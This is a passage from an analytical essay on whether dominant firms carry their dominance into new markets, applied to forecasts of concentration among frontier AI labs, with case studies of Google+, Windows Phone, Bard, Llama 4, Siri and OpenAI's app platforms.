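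The share of failures, 209 of 252 platforms or 83 percent, depends on how long the researchers searched, so it doesn't show how often platforms fail. Working Capital Review presented the numbers as a survey of 252 platforms, but in an article that BusinessDay reprinted, the three researchers explain that they tried to find as many failed American platforms as possible. Another year of searching might have produced 300 failures and a share of 87 percent. A platform also had to be among the largest companies in the world to count as a success, while a failure could be any size, so a platform that survived as a modest private business belongs to neither group. The failures include start-ups that sold themselves to rivals for high prices as well as ones that went bankrupt.

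Most of the 209 seem to have been young companies. In a summary of the researchers' book, the former IBM executive Irving Wladawsky-Berger gives a median life of three years and says that 174 were marketplaces or similar services that bring users together. A dominant firm can keep a weak product going much longer, as Microsoft did with its phones.

Cusumano and his co-authors call mistiming perhaps the most typical mistake and give Windows Phone as their example. Evidence on successful products from the BCG Henderson Institute, the Boston Consulting Group's think tank, weakens this lesson. The institute's researchers studied 57 business ecosystems (networks of independent firms that work together around a product) and found that almost half of those that won a majority of their market had entered later and overtaken a pioneer. Nintendo, for example, entered video games after Atari and had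 68 percent of the market in 1985.

The study of the 57 ecosystems is also the source of another popular figure, that fewer than 15 percent last. As MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Business Ecosystems Rise (and Often Fall)* reported, about half never reached a 50 percent share of their market. Another quarter reached it and then lost at least half of their peak share within seven years. One in ten was still large but shrinking. The rest, including Windows and Amazon, had kept a dominant share for an average of 23 years. The result is a product of three stages:

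0.50 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.15

Half of the ecosystems won a majority, half of those kept it through the next stage, and about 60 percent of the ones that did still had it in the long run.

The 50 percent requirement makes this a hard test, because only one ecosystem in a market can have a majority at any time. If each of the study's 11 sectors were a single market, at most 11 of the 57 ecosystems, or 19 percent, could have passed, even if no leader had ever lost its position. The study covered several countries, so the real ceiling was somewhat higher, but a result below 15 percent is much less discouraging than it sounds. If the whole world were the market, the iPhone's operating system would fail the test, since most smartphones run Android.

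On the other hand, the study may have missed ecosystems that failed before analysts began to record their market shares. For that reason, Pidun, Reeves and Schüssler, who work with the institute, think the 15 percent figure is probably optimistic. The two problems bias the figure in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either.

Pidun and colleagues also draw too much from such a figure. They estimate that venture capital funds receive 100 billion dollars a year and that 60 percent of it goes into platforms and ecosystems. Applying a failure rate of 85 percent, they conclude that investors lose more than 50 billion dollars a year. But 85 percent is the share of ecosystems that did not achieve lasting dominance, and many of those are not worthless. Uber, for example, was in the group that had started to shrink, whose members still had about 60 percent of their markets on average.

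Their own research used a definition of failure closer to the everyday one. It covered more than 100 ecosystems that had dissolved, shrunk to an insignificant share or sold for much less than their initial funding. These had raised 185 million dollars on average, so many were start-ups, though the researchers also discuss Google+ and Internet Explorer. They blame the failure of Google+ on a rule that let anyone follow anyone else, which made contacts less valuable. But Twitter had the same rule and kept its users, so the rule cannot have been fatal in itself, though it may have hurt a network that people wanted for talking to friends.

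### Do established firms innovate less?

In *The Incumbent's Curse?*, Chandy and Tellis (2000) tested the common belief that established firms leave radical new products to outsiders. They identified 93 important innovations since 1850 in 49 kinds of household and office products that sold more than a million units in 1994. Three experts rated how new each technology was and how much it improved on the previous product. Of the 64 innovations with reliable data, 53 qualified as radical. They then checked which firm was first to sell each one, counting a firm as an incumbent if it was selling the previous generation of the product at the time, whatever its market share.

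Incumbents introduced 47 percent of the radical innovations. Their share rose from 27 percent before the Second World War to 74 percent after it. Chandy and Tellis suggest that large companies learned to give their divisions more independence and even to let them compete with each other. The Japanese company Hattori-Seiko, already a leading maker of mechanical watches, had two divisions working separately on new designs, and in 1969 it sold the first quartz watch with hands.

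The percentages come from a small sample, 8 of 30 innovations before the war and 17 of 23 after it. The sample also records only which firm sold each product first, and that firm may later lose the market. The researchers chose product categories that had become large by 1994, so they left out new kinds of products that never sold well. Such a sample would include Horizon Worlds only if virtual worlds on headsets had become a big business.

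The results are more encouraging for dominant firms that renew their own products than for those that enter someone else's market. Large incumbents introduced 30 percent of the radical innovations, while large firms from outside the category introduced 11 percent, or 6 of the 53. Google was an outsider when it launched Google+, as was Facebook when it launched Libra. Still, 11 percent is a large share for so few companies. Firms with 2,500 or more employees never made up more than 0.25 percent of American manufacturers.

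### Are leaders harder to displace than they used to be?

The economist James Bessen and his co-authors measure something closer to how often leading firms keep their position. They rank the firms in each industry by sales and calculate the chance that a firm in the top four will no longer be there four years later. According to Quartz's *Startups aren't disrupting industries like they used to*, that chance rose in the 1990s and has fallen since about 2000. EnterpriseAM quotes Bessen as saying it fell from over 20 percent to around 10 percent.

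The difference adds up over time. If a leader has a 20 percent chance of dropping out of the top four in each four-year period and never returns, its chance of still being there after 20 years is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. With a 10 percent chance, it is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent.

Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2021), in *Declining Industrial Disruption*, attribute most of the decline in disruption to software that leading firms build for their own use. Bessen (2023), in *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation*, gives the example of Walmart, whose systems manage more than 100,000 items per store and adjust stock quickly as demand changes. Smaller rivals cannot buy such a system or easily copy it. Acquisitions of challengers seem a less likely explanation, because the top four firms' acquisition rate peaked in the mid-1990s and then stayed roughly constant, according to Michel's summary of the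 research. Bessen and colleagues believe the effect of software is causal, but firms that expect to stay on top also have more reason to invest in it, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

Their findings cover dominant firms only in the markets those firms already lead. Microsoft's failure in phones does not appear in such data, because Microsoft kept its place in PC software. The method can also miss the decline of an entire industry. Bessen and colleagues point out that newspapers as a whole are in trouble, yet the four largest newspaper companies may remain the four largest until the end.

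More persistence does not have to mean high concentration, either. Bessen found that the chance of a top-four bank dropping out of the top four fell from 14.9 percent in the 1990s to 10.1 percent in the 2010s, while the four largest banks' share of the market grew from 14 to 20 percent. Four banks with 5 percent each add only 100 points to the HHI, so American banking remained far below the 1,800-point threshold for high concentration.

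Caskurlu, Hoberg and Phillips studied sudden technological changes across sectors and found that small firms gained value and invested more, while large firms on average lost value and sales growth. Leading firms may therefore be safer than they used to be in ordinary years but still lose ground when technology changes suddenly.

None of these researchers counted flagship launches by dominant firms. That would require choosing the firms at a fixed date, listing every product on which they publicly staked their position, recording the forecasts and waiting for the results. Choosing the products afterwards would bring back the original selection problem, because people forget quiet failures and come to see big successes as inevitable.

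### What the successful firms carried across

IBM spent about $5 billion on System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964 that replaced several incompatible lines in a market IBM already led. Like Itanium four decades later, System/360 had a new instruction set, so customers' existing programs would not run on it directly. But IBM built the smaller models to imitate its popular 1401, and they often ran the old programs faster than the 1401 had. Customers could replace the machine first and rewrite their software later. IBM had a strong incentive to make this easy because Honeywell had just introduced a computer that could take over programs written for the 1401. Cusumano and colleagues date the height of IBM's platform power to the 1960s and 1970s.

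Apple led the market for digital music players when it launched the iPhone in 2007. Steve Jobs, its chief executive, set a goal of selling 10 million phones in 2008, about 1 percent of all the mobile phones sold in a year, and Apple passed it that October. Apple could use its existing operating system, its shops and millions of customers whose payment cards it already had on file for buying music, but it had no phone apps from other companies. Jobs at first opposed letting them onto the phone, and Pidun and colleagues argue that the iPhone's ecosystem took off only with the App Store, which opened in July 2008. Apple also let the phone replace its music player, which a company determined to protect the iPod might not have done, and iPod sales soon began to fall.

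Microsoft launched Teams, its workplace chat and meeting program, in 2017, when many offices preferred Slack. It included Teams in Office subscriptions at no extra charge, so companies that already had Office paid more only if they wanted Slack. Employers could also move all their staff to Teams at once, whereas Google+ stayed empty because people waited for others to join. By July 2019 Teams had 13 million daily users, more than Slack had reported. Slack complained to the European Commission in 2020, and in 2025 the Commission accepted Microsoft's promise to sell Office more cheaply without Teams. Bundling gave Microsoft an advantage, but regulators limited how long it could bundle freely.

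Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, gained 100 million accounts within five days of its launch in July 2023. Its users could bring their Instagram contacts with them, and many Twitter users were unhappy with the changes Elon Musk had made since buying the company. Use of Threads then dropped steeply within weeks, and it could have been counted as a failure that autumn. Two years later, Meta reported more than 400 million monthly users. A product that looks like a success can also be judged a failure later. Internet Explorer's share of the browser market fell from 95 percent in 2004 to 5 percent in 2016, according to Eastwood's *Digital platforms*.

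Each firm brought something that removed the main obstacle for customers. IBM's customers didn't have to rewrite their programs, Microsoft's didn't have to make another purchase, and Meta's didn't have to find their contacts again. Apple is a partial exception because the apps that mattered most came later, but buyers wanted its phone even without them. Amazon's cloud business also fits the pattern. Bessen notes that Amazon created it by opening its internal computing platform to other companies for a fee, which spared start-ups the cost of building their own.

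Google's billion users gave Google+ many accounts but did not bring their circles of friends, and Microsoft's dominance in PCs made Windows Phone well known but did not bring it phone apps. A firm's size therefore matters less than whether its assets solve the new customers' problem. However, these successes are hand-picked, as the failures are, and they exclude any firm that brought the right asset to a new market and still failed.

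The same firm can also launch both successes and failures. IBM succeeded with System/360 but not the PS/2, Microsoft with Teams but not Windows Phone, and Meta with Threads but not Libra or Horizon Worlds.

### Who took the markets instead

| Failed launch | Who gained instead | Concentration of that market | Did the firm keep its old market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Phone | Google and Apple | Rose from an HHI of about 2,900 in 2009 to 6,800 in late 2015 | Yes, PC operating systems |
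| Fire Phone | Google and Apple | Rose, as above | Yes, US online retailing |
| Google+ | Facebook, later TikTok | High at first, then fell as TikTok grew | Yes, web search |
| Horizon Worlds | Roblox and Fortnite, to some extent | Little change | Yes, social networks |
| PS/2 | Compaq and other clone makers | Fell among PC makers, stayed high in processors and operating systems | Yes, mainframes |
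| OS/2 | Microsoft | Stayed very high | Yes, mainframes |
| Itanium | AMD and Intel's own x86 chips | Rose, as x86 replaced other designs | Yes, server processors, for most of two decades |
| Libra | Card networks, and Tether and Circle in dollar coins | Still high, with two issuers holding most dollar coins | Yes, social networks |

Personal computers are the only market where a dominant firm's failure left many more suppliers, and that happened only among the companies making the machines. Cusumano and colleagues describe how the PC split the old computer business, in which one company made everything, into separate layers for chips, machines, operating systems and applications. In 1995 the largest PC maker, Compaq, had about 10 percent of the world market, so the HHI for PC makers could not have been above about 1,000. But the judge in the Microsoft antitrust case found that the company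 had held more than 90 percent of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs every year for a decade, which by itself puts the HHI for that market above 8,100.

Microsoft lost in phones to Google, and Google lost in social networks to Facebook, so both markets went to other very large companies. Facebook then failed in payments. A forecaster who bet on any one of these companies to win the next market would have been wrong about half the time, and would have done much better betting that some very large company would win. But this may partly reflect which failures people remember, since they tend to remember the ones where a well-known company lost to another well-known company.

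Outside the table, too, the leading firm often changed without the market becoming less concentrated. eBay dominated online trading between consumers in China in the early 2000s, then lost its lead to Alibaba, which charged sellers nothing and held buyers' money until they were satisfied. StudiVZ had most of the social network users in German-speaking countries and had passed 15 million members by 2009, but Pidun and colleagues describe how it lost its lead once Facebook arrived.

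In game consoles, by contrast, none of the three makers, Nintendo, Sony and Microsoft, became dominant. Eastwood describes how all three sold their consoles at close to cost and earned their money from games. Because the consoles were cheap, many players bought more than one, and developers could afford to write for several. This use of several platforms, called multi-homing, explains the lack of a dominant maker better than the quality of any maker's strategy does. It suggests checking how many suppliers customers use before predicting a single winner.

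Every firm in the table kept its old market for years after the failure. A dominant firm can survive missing a new market as long as customers still need what it sells in the old one. Amazon lost money on its phone, but a bad phone gave its shoppers no reason to leave. Nokia, Microsoft's partner, was the exception among the companies involved, and lost its position as the leading phone maker. Smartphones were replacing the phones it already sold, so it could not fall back on its old market. IBM's mainframe business survived the PS/2, but over the following decades much of the computing that companies had once done on mainframes moved to smaller machines.

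## What AI concentration forecasts claim

Some people who expect a few companies to dominate AI name the one they expect to lead, or assume that today's leader will stay ahead. Others predict only that a few suppliers will sell the best models, without saying which. Only a forecast about a particular company can be wrong in the way IDC's Windows Phone forecast was.

### Why training costs favour a few labs

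The economic argument for concentration starts from the cost of making a model. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, distinguish three costs. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, costs the same however many people later use the model. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular job, adds a smaller fixed cost for each job. Running the finished model is cheap by comparison. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. In 2024 OpenAI charged about a dollar to generate 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which was probably close to its own cost.

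If F is the fixed cost, q the number of units sold and c the cost of running the model for one unit, then

average cost = F/q + c

Suppose F is 1 billion dollars and c is 50 cents. A lab that sells 1 billion units has an average cost of 1.50 dollars, and a lab that sells 10 billion has an average cost of 60 cents. At a price of one dollar, the larger lab earns 40 cents per unit and the smaller one loses 50 cents.

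Specialising offers little protection, because one general model can edit contracts, plan holidays and check computer code. A lab that served only lawyers would have to recover F from them alone, while a rival with a general model could spread F across all its customers. Economists call this economies of scope, the opposite of the diseconomies of scope that hurt IBM's PC unit.

How many labs can survive depends on the size of the market. Suppose customers buy 10 billion units a year at $1 each, and every lab must train a new model each year at a cost of $1 billion. If $5 billion remains after running costs, it can pay for training at five labs. Korinek and Vipra report that spending on compute (computing power) for frontier models has roughly tripled every year. If the training cost triples to $3 billion and the market stays the same size, the $5 billion pays for only one lab. If the market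 triples too, there is room for five again. Korinek and Vipra think it unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster. The cost argument predicts fewer labs only if costs rise faster, which nobody can check in advance.

The example also assumes that labs can hold the price at a dollar. In late 2024 the leading models were such close substitutes that, according to many observers, prices barely covered running costs. In the example, a price of 50 cents a unit leaves nothing for training, and every lab loses its whole F. Investors were covering the labs' losses, presumably because each hoped its lab would outlast the others.

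### Tipping and vertical integration

Korinek and Vipra see a precedent for AI in the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many firms entered those markets and lost money for years, until a shake-out left one or a few survivors with monopoly profits. Economies of scale and scope, network effects, data from users, and users' reluctance to switch drove that process.

Only some of these forces carry over to AI models. Economies of scale are at least as large. Network effects are much weaker, since someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when a stranger joins. Facebook's users would have had to persuade their friends to move to Google+ with them, a defence that AI labs mostly lack. User data helps improve a model but is not the main source of its quality, and the economist Joshua Gans has shown that it can favour a lagging firm if each extra batch of data helps less than the one before. Inertia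 protects leaders, partly because a flat monthly fee discourages people from subscribing to two services. Korinek and Vipra add that a lab with better models can use them to build the next model faster, an advantage that platforms never had.

Korinek and Vipra also worry about vertical integration, where one company owns several stages of production. Google designs its own AI chips, trains models on them, and puts the models into Gmail. In 2024, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier while developing competing models, and they warned that Microsoft could use this leverage to "strangle" OpenAI. They grant that integration can help customers, for example by replacing several companies' mark-ups with one.

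This part of the argument assumes that a large company's strength in an older business helps it in AI. The Teams launch is evidence that bundling can provide such help. Google had the data and the chips, and its researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. But the rise of these models caught the company by surprise. At the end of 2023 it had 7 percent of spending on generative AI, while products running on OpenAI's models had 69 percent (39 for OpenAI's ChatGPT and 30 for Microsoft's products). The market was highly concentrated whether one counts OpenAI and Microsoft separately, which adds about 2,400 points to the HHI, or as a single source of models, which adds about 4,800.

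### From one leader to sixteen labs

Korinek and Vipra's first draft, circulated in September 2023, described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had a significant lead. The version they presented to a panel of economists in April 2024, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), put Google level with OpenAI and everyone else far behind. The two leaders' models scored about 90 on a test of general knowledge, and the next best, from the French lab Mistral, scored 81. Korinek and Vipra doubted whether upcoming models from Meta, Amazon and xAI could compete.

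By November 2024, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4. The ranking came from LMSYS, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same request and choose the better one. The site turns these votes into scores, and the chance that one model beats another is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

where Δ is the first model's score minus the second's. OpenAI's best model had 1,340 points, and Anthropic's, in fourth place, had 1,286. The difference of 54 gives OpenAI's model a 57.7 percent chance of winning, not much better than a coin toss.

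That narrow gap is better evidence of close competition than the count of 16 labs. The original GPT-4 was 20 months old by then and had only 1,186 points, so OpenAI's newest model would have beaten it about 71 percent of the time, and a lab could pass it while still being well behind the newest model. Still, xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Anthropic, whose model ranked sixth in the April draft, had briefly topped the LMSYS ranking in March, before the economists met.

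OpenAI kept a large lead in users and revenue throughout, so its technical lead shrank much faster than its commercial one. Korinek and Vipra changed their description of the market accordingly, but not their theory of why it might concentrate later. They write that whether the early leaders can keep their advantage "remains to be seen". If a lab builds AI that can do any cognitive work, they expect market concentration to give its owner influence far beyond the economy.

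### AI 2027 and its shrinking lead

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) makes all three claims about dominance in a month-by-month story. It follows "OpenBrain", a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. Late in 2026 the others seem to be catching up, until OpenBrain releases a model ten times cheaper than its previous one. In July 2027 the other American labs release systems that approach the one OpenBrain had in January.

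The six-month gap is within the range the story began with, but more now happens in six months, because OpenBrain's own AI systems do most of its research and it makes about a year's progress in algorithms every month. By August the White House has a plan to seize the trailing companies' data centres for OpenBrain if China threatens America's lead. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent.

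The compute figures behind the story are less extreme. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expects the two or three largest labs each to use 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027. In Dean's breakdown, OpenAI uses 20 percent, Google's AI development 16, xAI 12, China's combined effort 12, Anthropic 11 and Meta 6. Those shares contribute about 1,100 points to the HHI. The total stays below 1,500, under the 1,800-point threshold for high concentration, even if all remaining users in America are treated as one firm and those in the rest of the world as another. Compute shares alone would therefore not give OpenBrain its dominance, which depends on the leader's research progress speeding up its further research.

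Dean also states that OpenAI's first place in these figures is an illustrative assumption. Some evidence supports the forecast that the labs' shares will grow. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were adding compute faster than the industry as a whole, although frontier labs did not yet use most of the industry's compute.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project reviewed the predictions in its AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that the scenario was wrong about the lead among the top American labs, which was zero to two months instead of three to nine. The scenario was about right on OpenAI's revenue, which was running at about 20 billion dollars a year, slightly above the predicted 18 billion. OpenAI's valuation reached 500 billion dollars about four months late. Overall, the quantities the group had forecast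 were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

One reader of the February grading objected that no company was in the lead any more, because different labs were ahead in different areas, and asked which company held the zero-to-two-month lead. The objection is fair, since a lead is hard to check if the leader isn't named. Readers had similarly objected to the original scenario, because one model was regularly overtaking another. The AI Futures Project answered that there are "pretty strong returns to scale in AI" and that winner-take-all pressures would intensify once AI began to speed up AI research. It expected one leader and a few close followers.

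In another exchange, a member of the group accepted that the race was closer than expected and counted this against the scenario. But the same person still thought a single leader was a reasonable guess, because the tie might be due to OpenAI's stumbles, and regression to the mean, the tendency of unusual results to give way to ordinary ones, would bring back a lead of a couple of months within a few years. This argument works only if a lead of that size is ordinary, and the history is too short to establish that. OpenAI was clearly ahead in 2023 and barely ahead in late 2024. Under Sutton's random-walk benchmark, a forecaster needs a reason to expect a lost lead to return. A lead of a couple of months is also shorter than the scenario's original minimum, and any lab could hold it, so it would not show that one firm stays ahead.

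In another update in August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. It judged that the scenario had been roughly right to put Chinese models six months behind, but it gave no new figure for the lead among American labs.

### Open models that were supposed to fall behind

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, like Kokotajlo a former OpenAI researcher, argued that nearly all progress in algorithms was coming from the leading labs, which had stopped publishing it. He concluded that outsiders would lose track of the latest methods, and he expected "far more divergence ahead" between labs, between countries, and between proprietary models and open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

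*It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* quotes this prediction and says it is not holding up, citing Epoch AI's estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by only about a year. The post also argues that AI 2027 should have included open models, partly because their risks are harder to control once anyone can download them.

People who graded Aschenbrenner's essay in 2026 disagreed about how badly this part had failed. One called it the essay's clearest miss, because the best open models from Chinese developers were only three to six months behind. A critic replied that the frontier was still far ahead, and that investors would not be investing so much in the leading labs if they had no lasting advantage. The grader answered that releasing a capability first does not by itself keep it scarce, since a lab may be first every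 time and still see a cheap near-equivalent appear within months. Aschenbrenner was right on a narrow reading of his claim, that the very best models would remain proprietary.

There were good reasons to expect a wider gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. But a follower doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's spending. It can, for example, use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the cost example, suppose distillation and other borrowed ideas let a follower produce a comparable model for 100 million dollars instead of 1 billion. If it sells only 1 billion units, its average cost is 10 cents plus 50 cents, or 60 cents, the same as the leader's at 10 billion units. The leader then has no cost advantage from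 scale, although it still releases its models first.

### Naming the winners

*Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, posted by the forecasting company FutureSearch around the start of 2026, predicts that Anthropic will have the best AI systems at the end of the year. It ranks five labs on the quality of their models, data, compute, talent, and use of AI in their own research. Google has the best average rank, 2.0, ahead of Anthropic with 2.6 and OpenAI with 2.8, but FutureSearch picked Anthropic because it gave more weight to talent and the use of AI in research.

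The pick depends on how much more. Anthropic ranks first on model quality, talent and automated research but last on data and compute, while Google ranks second, third, third, first and first. If talent and automated research each count w times as much as the other three, the totals are

Anthropic: 11 + 2w
Google: 4 + 6w

and the lower total wins. Anthropic comes out ahead only if w is greater than 1.75. The forecast is therefore a judgement that people and coding tools matter nearly twice as much as data and chips, or more. FutureSearch had helped with the timeline forecast for AI 2027 and shares its view that automated research will decide the race.

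FutureSearch tentatively tied Google and OpenAI for second place and warned that its forecast could change quickly because xAI had just raised $20 billion. The forecast is for the end of 2026, so it can't be checked yet. Even a correct pick would be weak evidence of a lasting lead, because the lab in first place on that date may have been behind a few months earlier.

The economic historian Brad DeLong instead expects the technology giants that were dominant before the AI boom to remain so. DeLong (2025), in *Monopoly Profits, AI Arms Races, & the Mirage of Silicon Valley Platform-Oligopoly Disruption*, calls the idea that AI will produce new Googles and Facebooks "pure mirage", although users may gain a great deal. DeLong was answering Charles Ferguson, who had argued that AI was undermining Google, Microsoft and Apple, and that their products, unlike new ones, were "burdened by history".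 DeLong's title suggests that the giants have the advantage because they can fund an arms race from their monopoly profits, whereas a new lab has to persuade investors to fund it.

The ownership of compute supports DeLong. Epoch AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from these companies and other cloud providers. The giants can therefore earn money from AI even when customers prefer someone else's model, much as Microsoft could count on being paid for MS-DOS if customers rejected OS/2. However, OpenAI's valuation of $500 billion suggests that investors already saw it as something like a new Google, though a valuation is itself a forecast. DeLong may be right that the giants will collect the profits but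 wrong that they will make the leading models.

### Where dominance has to carry over

The cost argument is that few labs will survive if training is expensive enough relative to the market. Korinek and Vipra argue for this mechanism rather than assuming it. The survivors could all be newcomers, so the argument doesn't depend on any company's strength carrying over, and the failed launches of IBM or Microsoft are no evidence against it. It is weaker if revenue grows faster than costs, or if followers can easily copy the leaders.

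AI 2027 (Kokotajlo et al.) argues that a lab's lead would grow once AI does the research, but it assumes a starting lead of three to nine months, which turned out to be too high. A smaller lead does not refute the argument, since a lab could pull away from a lead of a few weeks if the feedback from AI doing research were strong enough, but it does make it harder to predict which lab would do so.

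Aschenbrenner also predicted that secrecy would widen the gap between open and proprietary models, a claim that people could test within two years. Labs did keep their methods secret, but the gap did not widen as he expected.

FutureSearch and AI 2027 forecast how AI labs will fare in a market where they already compete. A new model usually updates a lab's existing product, serving the same customers for similar work. Chandy and Tellis found that large established firms were much better represented among the innovators in their own categories than large outsiders were, which gives some reason to expect today's labs to keep up. DeLong's forecast and the worry about vertical integration are closer to the flagship launches, because they involve companies that became dominant in search, office software or online retailing and must now succeed in a different market. Google's money and customers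 brought people to Google+ but did not keep them using it. Those advantages help more in AI, because money buys compute directly and an office-software company can offer a model to workers who already use its programs every day.

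## AI launches that disappointed

When Google launched its first chatbot, Bard, it had most of the advantages that DeLong describes, and the launch still went badly. Google already had a model similar to ChatGPT when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had demonstrated this model, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the public. In December 2022, CNBC reported that Google's managers had told staff that a chatbot's errors would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. IBM's mainframe divisions had made much the same complaint about the PCjr.

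Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023. In its advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken one in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

A year later Google had renamed the service Gemini and changed the model behind it twice. By April 2024 Korinek and Vipra ranked Google's best model level with OpenAI's. In mid-2025, however, Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* that Gemini scored very highly on tests but that people seemed to use it much less than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. That autumn the Gemini app passed 650 million monthly users, while ChatGPT had about 800 million a week. Google thus took about fourteen months to catch up in model quality and more than two and a half years to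 come near ChatGPT in users.

Thompson, who had worried about Google in early 2023, admitted that it had done better than he expected. He credited it with the best infrastructure of the large technology companies and the best data, partly because websites can't block the crawler that feeds its search engine without losing search traffic. Unlike Google+, Gemini is useful to people whose friends don't use it, so a better model was enough to make it worth trying again.

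### Llama 4 and the assistant that grew anyway

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's investors that the goal for Llama 4, the next version of the company's open-weight model, was to lead the field. He also said he expected Meta's AI assistant to reach more than a billion people that year.

Meta released the first Llama 4 models in April 2025 and announced that one of them ranked second on the voting site formerly run by LMSYS. But Meta had entered a special version tuned for conversation, and the version it released ranked 32nd when the site tested it. Thompson called the release disappointing and "in at least one case, deceptive". Meta also delayed its largest model. Zuckerberg then offered some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars to join Meta, and the company paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a data company whose chief executive he wanted for his new laboratory.

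Zuckerberg's other forecast came true in May 2025, when Meta reported a billion monthly users for its assistant, a month after the release that critics had written off. Meta had built the assistant into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, so people came across it without choosing a model. The count has the same weakness as the figures for Google+, since a monthly user may have tapped a button only once. But in his 2026 essay *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans judged that Meta's numbers seemed good, and argued that typical users see little difference between chatbots. He also listed Meta as having dropped off the frontier "for now".

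Llama 4 disappointed because it was weaker than Meta had promised. None of the causes of the older failures applied, since developers had already built on earlier Llama models and users did not need their friends to join first. Developers could easily switch to another open-weight model, such as those from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, so Meta could lose them quickly after a poor release.

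A lab can repair a weak model by itself, and it gets frequent chances to do so. Suppose each new release gives a lab that has fallen behind a one-in-three chance of drawing level. With four releases a year, its chance of drawing level within the year is

1 − (2/3)⁴ = 0.80

or 80 percent, while a company with one release a year has a 33 percent chance. The real odds are lower if the same fault spoils each attempt. Zuckerberg seems to have feared this, because he replaced the people in charge instead of waiting for the next model.

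### Siri

In June 2024 Apple announced a new version of Siri, its voice assistant, that would draw on a user's messages and calendar, understand what was on the screen and carry out tasks inside apps. Apple advertised these features with that autumn's iPhones. In March 2025 it postponed them and withdrew an advertisement. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, later said that the first design could not reach the quality Apple wanted.

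Adner's concept of co-innovation risk describes this failure well. Like Philips with its high-definition televisions, Apple had sold a product that depended on an invention nobody had finished, though Apple was trying to make the missing invention itself. Thompson thought the biggest obstacle to relying on a partner was Apple's idea of itself as a company that makes both hardware and software, a cultural explanation of the kind Dosi would favour.

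Apple gave way on this point in January 2026, when it and Google announced that Apple's next models, including the ones behind Siri, would be based on Gemini. The delay had done little visible damage to Apple's older business, with iPhone revenue reaching 85.3 billion dollars in the last quarter of 2025, 23 percent more than a year before. Thompson had expected this, because people use ChatGPT and its rivals on their iPhones. The deal makes the market for models more concentrated, though, because Apple was one of the few companies that could have afforded to become a supplier, and it is now Google's customer instead.

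### Three attempts at an app platform

ChatGPT was the most popular chatbot when OpenAI tried to turn it into a platform. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services such as Expedia and Instacart. Two months later Sam Altman, its chief executive, told a group of developers that most plugins had not found a market, according to notes by one of them, Raza Habib. Many companies had thought they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT but really wanted ChatGPT inside their apps, according to the notes. OpenAI shut down plugins in April 2024.

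By then OpenAI had a replacement, GPTs, which it introduced in November 2023. These were versions of ChatGPT that anyone could adapt to a particular task without writing code. Users had already made more than 3 million when OpenAI opened a store for them in January 2024. That was over four times the number of apps in Apple's store when Windows Phone was struggling to catch up, but most GPTs took only a few minutes to make. OpenAI promised to pay American builders according to how much people used their GPTs.

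In October 2025 OpenAI tried again with full apps inside ChatGPT, from companies including Spotify, Zillow and Expedia, which had also been one of the first plugin partners. Such partners, like the payment companies that joined Libra, can lend their names to a launch without giving anything up.

Evans mocked the sequence ("An app platform! No, another app platform!") and suspected OpenAI of copying the form of older platforms without quite understanding why they had worked. He wrote that OpenAI still had no consumer product built on its models that clearly met a demand. The third attempt was only months old when he wrote, so his verdict on it was early.

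Evans attributes the problem to the partners' incentives. A company that supplies its service through someone else's chatbot gives up control of its customers, and Instacart, for example, earns all its profit from showing its customers advertisements. Windows Phone's problem was too few users, but ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users when Evans wrote. The cost of writing an app cannot be the main problem either. Evans points out that supporting both ChatGPT and Gemini takes much less code than writing for both iPhones and Android, and that AI can write much of it.

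Suppose a grocery service earns 4 dollars on an order in its own app and 1 dollar on an order through a chatbot, where it cannot show advertisements. The chatbot brings it 100 new orders but also takes over 50 that customers would have placed in the app. The service's profit changes by

(100 × $1) − (50 × $3) = −$50

If the chatbot's audience doubles, both kinds of order double and the service loses 100 dollars. A larger audience therefore makes the deal worse for the service, whereas adding users to a phone made it more attractive to developers. OpenAI would have to offer better terms, such as letting partners show their own advertisements.

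This is the only launch in this group that resembles most of the older failures, because it needed other companies' agreement. A travel company will not hand over its customers merely because the model is better, just as clone makers would not have paid IBM's back fees to get a faster Micro Channel. Bard's faults were in Google's own product, so Google could correct them without anyone else's agreement.

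### The model that OpenAI shelved

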